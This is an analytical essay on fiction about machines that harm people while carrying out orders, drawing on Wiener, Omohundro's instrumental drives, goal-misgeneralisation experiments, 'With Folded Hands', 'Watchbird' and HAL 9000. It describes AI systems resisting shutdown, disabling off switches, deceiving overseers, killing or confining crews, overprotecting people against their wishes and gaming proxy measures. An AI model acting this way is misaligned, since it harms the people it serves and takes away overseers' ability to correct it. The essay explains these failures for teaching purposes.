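# Machines that harm people while following a maintenance order: the misspecified-objective plot in fiction and film

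## The plot and the ideas needed to analyse it

In a recurring science fiction plot, a machine ordered to keep something safe, stable or running harms people while obeying the order. It may be looking after a spaceship, a country's defences or the human species. Its makers don't intend it to kill, and the order they give sounds reasonable. The machine carries it out competently, and people die or lose their freedom because they are in the way or can be used as material. The most famous example is HAL 9000, a ship's computer given conflicting orders in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968).

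In most of these stories, the machine has what people who work on AI safety call a misspecified objective, a goal that leaves out or misstates something its makers care about. This is one way for a system to fall short on alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its makers and users intend. The stories have become a common way to explain the problem to newcomers, and the comparison has drawn more interest now that companies give repair and maintenance work to AI agents, systems that take actions with tools such as a command line. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, uses many of these stories but tells readers to treat them as illustrations rather than arguments. That advice seems right, because a writer can make any order end in disaster, so a story can help explain a failure but is not evidence that the failure is likely.

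### Four steps

Stripped of its setting, the plot runs like this:

1. A machine receives an order to maintain or protect something.
2. It gains the means to act alone, such as control of the doors, the weapons or the repair tools.
3. People turn out to obstruct the order, or to be useful material for it.
4. The machine harms them, and resists when they try to correct it or switch it off.

The plot requires a change only in the machine's situation, such as a part breaking, supplies running out, or the crew starting to talk about a shutdown. A human caretaker with the same badly worded instruction would probably ask somebody at this point. The machine can proceed without asking, and its order gives it no reason to wait.

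Revolt is a different plot, because the robots reject the purpose their makers gave them. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which brought the word "robot" into science fiction in 1920, a robot named Radius tells the factory manager's wife that he will not work for her, that he does not want a master, and that he wants to be master over people. By then robots elsewhere have founded an organisation at Le Havre, issued a manifesto to robots everywhere, and seized firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. A newspaper in the same act reports that robot soldiers have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, but those robots were apparently obeying their commander. The manager regards such wars as passing troubles, though he has bought a gunboat in case the robots revolt.

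In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet, a computer network that runs American defences, starts a nuclear war in self-defence after coming to see all people as a threat. AISafety.info reports that many people in the field dislike Skynet as an illustration of AI risk because popular culture sees it as malicious, while the worry is about machines that are merely amoral. Others defend the comparison.

We can tell the plots apart by imagining that a station's crew agrees to leave and the machine can do its work without them. Radius would still want to rule them. Skynet would have to consider that they might come back armed. A maintenance machine would have no further reason to harm them, unless it needed their bodies for parts. This plot can overlap with self-defence, though, because a machine may also protect itself in order to carry out its task.

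### Wishes granted to the letter

The pattern is much older than computers. In Goethe's ballad *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice"), written in 1797, a sorcerer's pupil, alone in the house, uses his master's spell to make a broom fetch water for a bath. The broom carries water from the river until it has filled the tub and every basin, but the boy has forgotten the word that turns it back into an ordinary broom. He splits it with a hatchet, and both halves get up and carry water. The house floods until the master comes home and orders the brooms into the corner.

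The order in Goethe's poem is mostly fine. The boy wanted water in the tub and got it, but he had no way to stop the work once there was enough, and the one repair he tried made the problem worse.

W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw* (1902) puts the fault in the request itself. A retired soldier gives the White family a dried paw that grants three wishes, and Mr White wishes for two hundred pounds. The next day, a man from the firm where the Whites' son Herbert works tells them that Herbert has died in the machinery. The firm admits no liability but offers the parents two hundred pounds in compensation. Some days after the funeral, Mrs White makes her husband wish their son alive again. Herbert has been dead for ten days, and his father could recognise the body only by its clothing. Like the first wish, the second is underspecified, because it asks for life without specifying the condition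 of the body. When something knocks at the door, Mr White makes his last wish just before his wife gets the bolt open, and the road outside is empty.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, used both tales to warn about automation. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins by disputing the public's belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a program that learned to play checkers and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He added that even if people can in principle understand everything a machine does, they may not reach that understanding until long after the machine has finished.

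Wiener observed that the sorcerer's apprentice might have drowned if he had had to search his master's library for the right charm. In Wiener's industrial version, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In his military version, a machine learns from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice the country's survival to win on points.

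The danger Wiener described therefore has two parts. People give the machine an incomplete account of what they want, and they cannot interfere in time once it has started. In Jacobs's story the harm comes from the incomplete instruction, and in Goethe's it comes from the inability to interfere. When both problems are present, Wiener wrote, people had better be sure that the purpose they give the machine is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

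Wiener told the stories again in his book *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) and stated their common thread more sharply. Magic is literal-minded, and he expected learning machines to be literal-minded too. A machine instructed to win a war game will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless the definition of victory includes survival. The planners of such a war would be like people who ask for the £200 and "forget to mention that the son should survive". Ordinary wishes rarely go so wrong, he explained, because a person who pursues a goal checks progress along the way and can turn back. That protection is lost if the checking happens inside a machine that nobody can inspect until the end. Wiener said that he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle that let him take over.

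Some of his tales fit the point better than others. He also cites the fisherman and the jinni from the *Arabian Nights*, but that jinni has vowed to kill whoever frees him, which has more to do with spite than literal-mindedness. Even the monkey's paw is a doubtful example. The soldier in Jacobs's story explains that a holy man enchanted it to show that people who interfere with fate do so to their sorrow. An indifferent power could deliver two hundred pounds in countless ways, most of them harmless, but the paw does it in a way that destroys the family. A story about a machine without malice needs to explain why the machine would choose a harmful way of doing the job over the harmless ones.

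### Omohundro's chess robot

The terms researchers now use help supply such a reason. A proxy objective is a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. In Wiener's factory, the number of bottles is a proxy for profit. A side effect is a change the machine causes in something its objective does not include, such as the life of Mr White's son. An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps with another goal, as when a person buys a ticket to see a film.

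In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used the idea of instrumental goals to argue that many objectives, including harmless-looking ones, lead to the same troublesome tendencies. He called these tendencies "drives" and claimed that they would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design.

His starting point is the standard account of rational choice in economics. A utility function *U* assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for better. The system then estimates how likely each outcome *o* is if it takes action *a*, and picks the action with the highest expected utility:

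EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

In *AGI-08 Talk*, given in March 2008 and later put online, Omohundro (2009) argued that a machine would behave like this because any other pattern of choice wastes resources by the machine's own standards. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles forever. He argued that a system that can examine and improve itself would remove such flaws.

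Suppose the system is a chess robot and *U* counts the games it wins. If someone switches it off, it wins no more games, so every outcome in which it is off has a low value. Any action that makes a shutdown less likely raises the expected number of wins, unless the action loses more games than it saves. Staying on becomes an instrumental goal, though nobody programmed that goal into the robot and it does not fear death. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) remarked that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this, while adults at some of his lectures stood up and shouted.

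*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a text on Omohundro's site Self-Aware Systems, argues that if the chess robot's model of the world predicts that an engineer will keep trying to unplug it, killing the engineer becomes a useful step, because "nothing in the simple chess utility function gives a negative weight to murder". The death would be a side effect of trying to win at chess. Omohundro also said in the talk that space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, and a system with a narrow goal has no built-in reason to avoid hurting people when it acquires them. The plot needs machines that resist correction and treat people as material, and the drives for self-protection and resources account for both behaviours.

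The talk also gives an example of a proxy objective. The chess robot will have a register that records its wins. If a designer tells the system to make that number as large as possible, it may raise the number directly instead of playing chess. Omohundro's remedy is to state the goal in terms of what should happen in the world, so that only real wins count. This addresses fake wins but does not protect the engineer, because a robot with the goal of winning real games has just as much reason to stay plugged in.

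Omohundro (2007), in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives*, defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so a system designed to counteract them does not refute him. The argument also has exceptions. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and a weaker AI that destroys itself to clear the way for a stronger one with the same goal. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, looked for weaknesses in the wider theory that grew out of this work and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed further. He approached it from four directions. One was the messiness of human motivation, since people have goals but few of them act like the chess robot.

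The argument's most important assumption is probably that the machine has foresight. A thermostat has a goal of sorts, but it will never try to stop anyone unplugging it, because it has no model of a future in which it is off. The argument applies only to systems that represent their own shutdown and plan around it, and people disagree about whether a machine clever enough to do that would still read its orders so literally.

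### A station with six people on it

An invented example shows how a harmful plan can score highest without any malice. A company puts a computer in charge of a space station with a crew of six. The company wants the station to be safe, but safety is hard to measure, so it scores the computer on a proxy objective, the number of fault-free hours out of the next 100. The computer compares three plans. The first is to carry out repairs around the crew, who use the equipment, open hatches and get in the way. The second is to lock the crew in their quarters, where they can't touch the equipment. The third is to vent the air, which would kill the crew and also remove the risk of fire. The first column of scores shows the predicted number of fault-free hours for each plan.

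| Plan | Fault-free hours | Less 0.6 per death | Also less 1.1 per person locked in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repair around the crew | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Lock the crew in | 96 | 96 | 89.4 |
| Vent the air | 99 | 95.4 | 95.4 |

The computer vents the air to gain nine hours, and six people die as a side effect. Its calculation does not include people, so their deaths count neither for nor against venting.

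The obvious fix is to deduct points for each death. Venting beats locking by 3 points and there are six people aboard, so any deduction of more than 0.5 points per death makes venting score lower than locking. With a deduction of 0.6, venting falls to 95.4 and the computer locks the crew in their quarters. An outright ban on killing would lead to the same choice. Much like Mrs White with her second wish, the company has corrected one omission and run into another, because it never mentioned freedom.

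Suppose the company now also deducts 1.1 points for each person locked in. Locking drops to 89.4, below the 90 for repairing around the crew. But venting still scores 95.4, so the computer goes back to venting, because the deduction for deaths was only large enough to put venting below locking's earlier score. To make patient repair score highest, the company must also raise the deduction for each death above 1.5 points, which is the 9-point gap between 99 and 90 divided by six people.

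The right deduction per death also depends on circumstances. Under the simpler scheme, which takes off 0.6 points per death and nothing for confinement, the deduction stops the machine from killing a crew of six. If four of them go home, venting the air on the remaining two loses only 1.2 points. Venting then scores 97.8, against 96 for locking them in, so the same deduction no longer protects them.

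Wiener wrote in 1964 that the "failsafe" devices then in fashion were useful against dangers that engineers already understood, but had very little value against dangers that nobody had recognised. Each deduction on the station is such a safeguard, and the company can write it only after somebody has thought of the harm.

Omohundro's argument applies when the crew can reach an off switch. Suppose again that there are six crew members, and that the score falls by 0.6 for each death and by nothing for confinement. Suppose also that a locked-in crew has a 10 per cent chance of cutting the computer's power at the start, and that hours after a shutdown earn nothing. The expected score for locking them in is then 0.9 × 96, or 86.4. Venting still earns 95.4, because it leaves nobody to reach the switch, so it is again the best of the three plans. If the computer can also disable the switch before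 it locks the doors, locking them in scores 96 again, just ahead of venting. Disabling the switch therefore adds 9.6 points to that plan, although the company's scoring rule contains nothing about a switch.

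## "With Folded Hands" and "Watchbird": guardian machines that protect too much

The computer on the invented station locked the crew in their quarters because its scoring rule deducted points for deaths but not for confinement. In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands*, the same omission affects a whole society. *Astounding Science Fiction* published the novelette in July 1947, and Sam Moskowitz reprinted it in his anthology *Doorway Into Time* (1966).

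### The humanoids come to Two Rivers

Underhill, the main character, sells androids, bulky household robots that can do only routine tasks. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a shop that wasn't there the week before. It is staffed by small black robots called humanoids, from the distant planet Wing IV. Their nameplates carry the slogan "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm", which they call their Prime Directive. One of them offers Underhill a free trial at home and tells him that the humanoids have already eliminated unhappiness on many other planets.

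The takeover that follows is mostly commercial. A humanoid turns up at Underhill's office the next morning and asks him to sign over his property in exchange for its services, since human enterprise "is no longer necessary". One of his salesmen quits after his new humanoid tells him he doesn't have to work any more. The bank stops lending, and Underhill loses his business in a legal system where every judge and lawyer already has a humanoid assistant. He watches a humanoid drive a bulldozer into the walls of his agency.

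The humanoids start restricting people as soon as they begin serving them. When Underhill drives through a stop light, a humanoid filling in for the police explains that driving is too dangerous for people and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. At home, his wife Aurora has accepted the free trial and is delighted with it. The machine cooks, gives their daughter a music lesson and rebuilds the house, fitting sliding doors that Underhill can't open. He asks for door knobs so he can get into the bathroom by himself, and the humanoid replies that people have no need to open doors. It doesn't want him to shave himself either. Kirkus Reviews, describing a 1996 edition of *The Humanoids*, the novel that grew out of the story, says the humanoids ban anything "dangerous, exciting, or new".

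The humanoids also forbid suicide, and they operate on the brains of people who resist them. According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay on the story's robots, the operation removes both the impulse to rebel and the memory of having rebelled. Tangent Online's article on the 1950 *Dimension X* radio version calls the operation a lobotomy that leaves people passive and accepting.

The Underhills' lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids and to have spent nearly fifty years running from them. He had discovered a physical force called rhodomagnetics, which led to a war that destroyed his planet. In his grief he built the humanoids to help people, and he made them impossible for people to exploit. His one privilege is an amendment to the Prime Directive that bars the humanoids from entering the place where he lives, helping him or hindering him unless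 he asks.

With Underhill's help, Sledge builds a device that aims a rhodomagnetic beam at Wing IV, where a central brain controls every humanoid. He hopes to end the directive, but the device fails. The humanoids take him away for surgery, and he comes back happy, with no memory of his earlier life. According to the plot summary at Writing Atlas, they blame his old beliefs on a brain tumour. They drive Underhill home, and he sits with folded hands because he has nothing left to do.

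Sledge's precaution made sense after such a war. If no person can redirect the humanoids, no general can use them as an army. But it also kept Sledge, their inventor, from redirecting them once he saw what they were doing. He had left out the means of human control that Wiener would later want in a self-steering car.

### Why the directive leads to surgery

The conflict in "With Folded Hands" comes from the humanoids' directive rather than from any misunderstanding. The directive requires them to obey people and also to guard them, and guarding takes priority whenever an order carries a risk. A humanoid knows that Underhill wants door knobs, and it gives him a reason for refusing.

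A little arithmetic shows how far that goes. Let *h* be the expected harm when a person does something and *m* the expected harm when a humanoid does it instead. A machine that only minimises harm will take over whenever *h* is larger than *m*. A machine that also valued freedom would take over only when

*h* − *m* > *v*

where *v* is what it is worth to the person, in the same units, to do the thing himself. Suppose that a drive across town carries a 1 in 10 million chance of death with Underhill at the wheel and a 1 in 20 million chance with a humanoid. The difference is 1 in 20 million, and most people would accept a risk like that just to choose their own route. With *v* at zero, it is enough to take Underhill out of the driver's seat for good.

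The humanoids' skill makes this worse. Each improvement lowers *m*, so there are more things a humanoid can do more safely than a person. Underhill's old androids spilled the soup and never threatened anybody's freedom, because people were better than they were at nearly everything. The humanoids are better than people at shaving and opening doors, so the ban covers both.

The humanoids also claim to exist for the happiness of mankind, but idle, supervised people become miserable. They could cheer Underhill up by giving him back his car and his agency, but that would put him at risk again. An operation on his brain would end the misery while leaving all the safety measures in place. If a machine's only objectives are safety and happiness, the operation is the better choice. It resembles Omohundro's example of a chess robot that raises the number in its own register, because it changes how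 the patient feels without changing what made him unhappy.

Adding a term for freedom would help only if the machine measured freedom well. For example, if it counted complaints, the operation would again produce a perfect score, because the patients stop complaining. The humanoids would have to ask people beforehand and accept a refusal. Sledge's amendment does this for one man, and it works as far as we see, though he could apparently have written it for everybody.

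I think "With Folded Hands" illustrates a misspecified objective only for readers who believe that people's choices matter apart from how they feel. Aurora and the salesman are happy, and so is Sledge after his surgery. A reader who thinks a good life consists entirely of feeling content would have trouble saying what these people have lost, and could conclude that the humanoids haven't gone wrong at all.

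In a 1991 interview, Jack Williamson traced the emotional force of "With Folded Hands" to his early childhood on a ranch in the mountains of Sonora, Mexico. His mother was terrified of the surroundings and kept him too long in a crib that his father had built. He felt overprotected by people he couldn't hate because he loved them, which may be why the story's humanoids are so polite. In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, William H. Stoddard places the story in a literary argument, as a second look at the benevolent robots that Isaac Asimov had governed with his Three Laws.

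### How the watchbirds widen "murder"

The machines in Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird" (*Galaxy Science Fiction*, February 1953) have the much narrower job of stopping murders before they happen. They fly over every city and town in the country. Scientists have found that most murderers give off unusual brain waves and glandular signals just before they act. When a watchbird detects these signs, it dives and stuns the attacker with an electric shock.

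Some killers don't give off the signals, so birds that relied on them alone would stop only an estimated 70 per cent of murders. The manufacturers therefore add learning circuits. The birds look for new ways to recognise murder, and each one flashes what it learns to all the others. Nobody monitors them. Gelsen, one of the seven manufacturers, is uneasy about this, and his chief engineer, Macintyre, reassures him by reciting the five conditions in the circuits:

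1. The purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is an act of violence in which one living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another.
3. Certain chemical and electrical changes give most murderers away.
4. Some living organisms commit murder without those changes.
5. Data that fit the definition in condition 2 can reveal these murderers too.

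Macintyre considers this foolproof, and at first it works. One bird stuns a robber who is about to shoot a grocer. Another kills a hired gunman who feels nothing about his work and gives off no signals. Violent crime falls by half, and then by half again. After that, the birds begin to stop other people, roughly in this order:

| Whom the birds stop | The supposed victim | Does condition 2 cover it? |
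| --- | --- | --- |
| A slaughterhouse worker | Livestock | Yes |
| Prison staff at an execution | The condemned man | Yes |
| A farmer with a whip | His horse | Yes, as maltreatment |
| Hunters and fishermen | Deer and fish | Yes |
| An old man with a newspaper | A fly | Yes |
| An engineer at the factory | A watchbird he tries to switch off | Only if a machine is alive |
| A surgeon | The patient he cuts open | Yes, read literally |
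| A driver who wants a nap | The car he tries to switch off | Only if a machine is alive |
| Farmers ploughing | The Earth | Only if a planet is alive |
| Farmers harvesting | Grain | Yes |

The old man's heart fails after a mild shock, and the surgeon's patient dies while a watchbird guards him. By the end, the birds are defending radios against their owners and killing wolves that attack rabbits and rabbits that eat vegetables. Farmers can't harvest, and parts of the country face famine. The watchbirds look only for violent acts, so they do nothing about starvation, whereas Williamson's humanoids would have fed everyone.

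Gelsen first responds to the trouble by telling the meat packers to mechanise their slaughtering. This fits condition 2, which covers only killing by a living organism, and would presumably have worked until the birds began to count machines as alive.

Macintyre later admits that everybody had assumed the birds would think as people do, and says, "We ought to have qualified the conditions". Gelsen answers that people would first have to know what murder is, and that if they knew that, they wouldn't need the birds. He overstates his case, since a rule that exempted surgeons and fishermen would have saved lives without anyone having to define murder. But he has a point, because a list of exceptions has the same weakness as the failsafe devices that Wiener described.

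The manufacturers gave the watchbirds no sense of self-preservation and planned to turn them off one by one at their weekly check. When one plant began to do this, the remaining birds took it as evidence that they were living organisms, which made switching one off a murder, and they stayed away from the factories. Survival became part of the watchbirds' goal itself, whereas for Omohundro's chess robot it is only a means to a goal. Engineers who looked only for instrumental reasons to resist a shutdown would miss this one.

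The birds also become more violent because of how they count murders. Their instructions allow them to kill a murderer if everything else fails. Their count has risen enormously since they started work, but only because they now classify many more things as murder. They conclude from the rise that stunning has failed and start giving lethal shocks.

Gelsen proposes to let the birds run down, which Macintyre expects to take six months to a year. The government refuses because people are already dying, which seems a reasonable objection. The manufacturers build Hawks, armoured machines that hunt watchbirds, and give them learning circuits more flexible than the watchbirds' own. To save time, they leave out the restricting circuits that Macintyre had hoped to design. Like the apprentice splitting the broom, they respond to an uncontrolled machine by making another. In the last lines, a Hawk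 that has been killing watchbirds discovers that there are other kinds of living organisms to kill.

### A fixed order and a learned goal

Williamson's Prime Directive never changes. The humanoids carry it out more completely as they gain control of the town, and a careful reader of the slogan could have predicted on the first day that freedom would suffer, because the slogan protects people only from harm. Sheckley's watchbirds, however, change their goal, and nobody reading the five conditions would have guessed that they would end up guarding parked cars. An inspector could catch the flaw in the humanoids by reading their orders, but would also need to test the watchbirds in situations they hadn't met before.

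The watchbirds come close to what researchers call goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training cases and then pursues the wrong thing in new ones. But as the table shows, the written definition already covered the livestock, the fish and the fly, so those cases are ordinary misspecification. The learned part of the failure is the idea that cars, radios and the Earth are alive.

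A well-known experiment isolates the learned part. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues taught an AI agent to play CoinRun using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success. In this simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and touching it ended the level.

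The reward, *R*, was exactly what the researchers wanted. It gave 1 point for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. A different reward, *R′*, could give 1 point for reaching the right-hand end of the level. The coin is at the end of every training level, so a successful run earns the same under both rewards. However long training goes on, you can't tell from the training scores which of the two goals the agent has learned.

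When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They distinguished this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end. An agent with a misgeneralised goal still dodges the enemies and clears the obstacles, but it goes to the wrong place.

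Whether a place is the wrong one depends on what the trainers intended. The same paper includes a maze test in which the agent chooses between lines and gems, and a preference for gems is misgeneralisation only if the agent was supposed to collect lines. Macintyre makes a similar point when Gelsen asks why the birds should protect fish. He replies that fish are living organisms and that people just don't think killing them is murder.

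Langosco and colleagues found that the agent became less likely to run past the coin as its training levels became more varied. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment and got the same failure with the coin in the middle of the level. They then trained an agent with coins scattered over the last 20 per cent of each level. This fairly small amount of variety was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins placed anywhere, instead of just going right.

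This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew to vary the coin's position. The watchbird manufacturers could have shown their machines surgeons and butchers before releasing them, but they would have been much less likely to think of including a man turning off his radio.

The success rate can also make the failure look smaller than it is. The paper *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports on a standard agent that trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. On test levels with the coin elsewhere, the agent still got it 59.13 per cent of the time, but a baseline agent managed 55.50 per cent. A character heading for the end of a level will often run into the coin on the way, and the paper suggests that the extra 3.63 percentage points may come merely from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. The standard agent may therefore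 not have been pursuing the coin at all.

The 2023 paper also tested an agent trained with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). This agent kept learning in the changed levels but received no reward information there. In one situation where the standard agent stays stuck, the ACE agent turns back for the coin. So a system can sometimes correct a misgeneralised goal without anyone telling it the right answer, at least in a game with one coin and after practice on the new levels. The watchbirds also kept learning after their release with nobody to correct them, but they drifted further from what their makers meant.

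## HAL 9000: a ship's computer given conflicting orders

According to Arthur C. Clarke, HAL 9000 behaves as it does because it has several orders and can't obey them all at once, whereas the humanoids and the watchbirds each had one badly worded purpose. Clarke wrote the screenplay of *2001: A Space Odyssey* with Stanley Kubrick, and his novel of the same name came out in July 1968, three months after the film. The film explains much less, and Kubrick gave a different account in interviews.

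### What happens aboard *Discovery*

HAL runs the spaceship *Discovery* on a voyage to Jupiter. Two astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three scientists are in hibernation. The film shows these events in order:

1. HAL tells Bowman that it can't shake off a suspicion that there is something odd about the mission. Bowman assumes that HAL is preparing a report on the crew's psychology.
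2. Moments later, HAL announces that a unit controlling the ship's antenna is about to fail. Bowman goes out in a small pod to fetch the unit and finds nothing wrong with it.
3. HAL suggests putting the unit back and letting it fail. Mission Control reports that, according to an identical computer on Earth, HAL has made a mistake. HAL blames human error.
4. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod where they think HAL can't hear them. They agree to disconnect it if it turns out to be wrong about the unit, and HAL reads their lips.
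5. While Poole is outside replacing the unit, HAL takes control of his pod, attacks him with it and severs his air line. Bowman goes after him in another pod, without a helmet. HAL then turns off life support for the three sleepers.
6. HAL refuses to let Bowman back in. He enters through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory modules one by one while HAL pleads with him to stop.

As HAL shuts down, a recorded briefing plays. Heywood Floyd, the official behind the mission, explains that an alien object buried on the Moon has sent a radio signal towards Jupiter, and that only HAL has known this during the voyage.

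Nobody in the film connects the secret with the killings, and viewers never learn whether the fault report was a mistake or a lie. At the airlock, HAL refuses to let Bowman in, saying "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it" and that it can't allow the astronauts to disconnect it. The first reason is one a maintenance machine would give. The second could serve the mission too, but a few minutes later HAL tells Bowman that it is afraid, which suggests it may also be protecting itself.

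### Kubrick's explanation: a breakdown

Kubrick left these gaps on purpose. The critic Joseph Gelmis writes in *The Film Director as Superstar* that early versions of the film had a narrator, whom Kubrick gradually removed. Kubrick told *Playboy* in 1968 that he didn't want to spell out "a verbal road map" that every viewer would feel obliged to follow.

When Kubrick did explain HAL, he described a breakdown. The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in "2001"?* quotes him as saying in 1969 that HAL had an emotional crisis because it "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility". His working papers are consistent with this. *What was HAL?* (Abrams, 2017) cites a February 1966 draft in which Kubrick calls HAL "a conscious being, capable of pain and pleasure". In another draft, partly reproduced in Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick*, a second HAL encourages Bowman to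 continue the disconnection because the first has become "dangerously unreliable".

According to an opinion piece in Mind Matters (2026), Kubrick's HAL simply ranks its conflicting orders, while Clarke's has something like a conscience. The film allows this reading of Kubrick's HAL, but Kubrick's own statements don't support it.

A computer that can't accept that it might be wrong is dangerous whether or not it has emotions. Suppose HAL starts by assigning a 1 in 1,000 chance that its fault report is wrong, and the evidence against the report (the unit is intact and HAL's twin computer disagrees) is 1,000 times more likely if the report is wrong than if it is right. HAL should then put the chance of its own error at about one half. But if it starts at zero, no amount of evidence can raise the figure, and the astronauts will seem to HAL to be planning to disable a sound computer for no reason.

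Kubrick took scientific advice on HAL from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing during the Second World War, and Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Good had written that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *Orga is not Mecha* (Heffernan, 2023) reports that Minsky was predicting machines that might one day harness the earth's resources for their own goals. That idea didn't reach the screen, since HAL never tries to acquire anything. Kubrick said he had learned from computer theorists that a machine cleverer than people and able to learn from experience would inevitably develop fear, love, hate and envy.

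Heffernan objects to the way fiction and AI research have fed each other. Good and Turing had drawn on fiction for their predictions, Kubrick drew on the scientists, and later researchers then took HAL as a model to aim at. If she is right, HAL resembles the machines that researchers worry about partly because of the researchers' own influence, so the resemblance isn't independent support for their worries.

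IBM also advised on the computer's design. Abrams found a letter in which Kubrick asked his assistant Roger Caras whether IBM knew that "a psychotic computer" was one of the film's main themes. Caras replied that he had told IBM about the deaths, and that the company had no objection as long as nobody associated its name with the failure.

One early draft contained a much plainer case of a bad rule. The computer, then called Athena, refuses to let Bowman leave the ship to recover an antenna that has broken off, because its Directive 15 forbids leaving the ship unattended. Bowman has to modify Athena's program before he can go, while the antenna drifts further away. The directive exists to protect the ship, but obeying it puts the ship's only link with Earth at risk.

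### Clarke's explanation: an order to lie

In Clarke's novel, the mission's planners have ordered HAL to hide its purpose from Bowman and Poole. Shmoop's study guide *Need to Know* explains that the planners feared the two men might give the secret away by their manner when talking to Earth. HAL is also committed to the truth, and Clarke writes that the conflict between secrecy and truth is slowly destroying its integrity. It has begun to make mistakes, like a neurotic who can't observe his own symptoms. The radio link through which Earth monitors HAL has become a kind of conscience, and Clarke hints that HAL reports a false fault to try to break the link, though it would never admit this to itself.

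The threat of disconnection also contributes to the killings. HAL might have endured the strain without that threat, according to LitCharts' *2001*, another study guide. HAL has never been unconscious and can't imagine what it would be like. After Poole's death, when Bowman starts to revive the three scientists, HAL opens the airlocks and lets the air out of the ship. This was also the third plan on the invented station.

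Clarke gave a tidier explanation in his sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, restarts the computer and works out what went wrong. He had built HAL to process information "without distortion or concealment", but officials then ordered it to keep a secret. The contradiction made HAL paranoid, and it decided to kill the crew so that it would have nobody left to hide the secret from. The order came from Floyd in the novel, but from the White House in Peter Hyams's film *2010* (1984), where Chandra complains bitterly that people who find lying easy told HAL to lie.

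This version doesn't quite fit the first novel, in which the three hibernating scientists already know the secret, so HAL has nothing to hide from them. The order to lie can explain why HAL began to fail, but explaining the scientists' deaths also requires the threat of disconnection.

In the sequel, however, HAL has to help the crew of a second ship escape from Jupiter, although it will be left behind and destroyed. In the film version, the crew lie to HAL about this at first, in case it refuses, but it agrees once Chandra tells it the truth. Omohundro's chess robot would not have agreed, because an honest explanation of why it could play no more games would give it no reason to accept that. On Clarke's later account, then, HAL resisted being switched off because of the position its orders had put it in, rather than because of a fixed desire to survive.

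The case for reading HAL as a machine with a misspecified objective therefore rests mostly on Clarke, especially the sequel. Kubrick's statements better support an explanation based on breakdown and fear. The first novel combines both explanations, since conflicting orders cause the breakdown, which leads to the threat that frightens HAL.

### Three orders and five possible actions

In Clarke's version, HAL has three basic orders, which are to report accurately, keep the secret from Bowman and Poole, and complete the mission. The table compares these with what HAL could have done, and the last column adds something that isn't in any of the orders.

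| Action | Reports accurately? | Keeps the secret? | Completes the mission? | Crew survives? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go on lying until arrival | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tell Bowman and Poole the truth | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ask Earth to lift the secrecy | Yes, if Earth agrees | No longer required | Yes | Yes |
| Accept disconnection | Has nothing to report | Yes | Uncertain | Yes |
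| Kill the crew | Yes, once all are dead | Yes | Yes, alone | No |

If we ignore the last column, killing the crew is the only action that satisfies every order without anybody else's agreement. It satisfies the order to deceive nobody aboard because nobody would be left aboard. If the crew's survival is a fourth order, killing them violates it, and asking Earth becomes the only action that could satisfy all four.

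The planners had prepared HAL to work without a crew. Clarke writes that it had orders for "the ultimate emergency", under which it would continue the mission alone. When Bowman asks for manual control of the hibernation system, HAL refuses and cites a subroutine that, as LitCharts notes, can put it in command of the ship. The subroutine applies when the crew are dead or incapacitated. Such a provision makes sense on a long voyage, because an accident could kill everybody aboard, but it also means that the crew's deaths don't count as a failure of the mission.

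Murder is a poor way for HAL to stop lying. After killing Poole, it tells Bowman that Poole's death is "too bad", so for a time it has more to conceal than before. It would also have to tell Earth exactly what it had done, or it would again be breaking the order to report accurately.

HAL had honest alternatives that would have been less harmful. Floyd's recording in the film shows that the planners meant to reveal the secret on arrival, so telling the astronauts early would have broken an order that was due to expire. Earth could also have lifted the secrecy with one message. In the novel, though, HAL's trouble began with the antenna, which it needed to ask Earth to do so.

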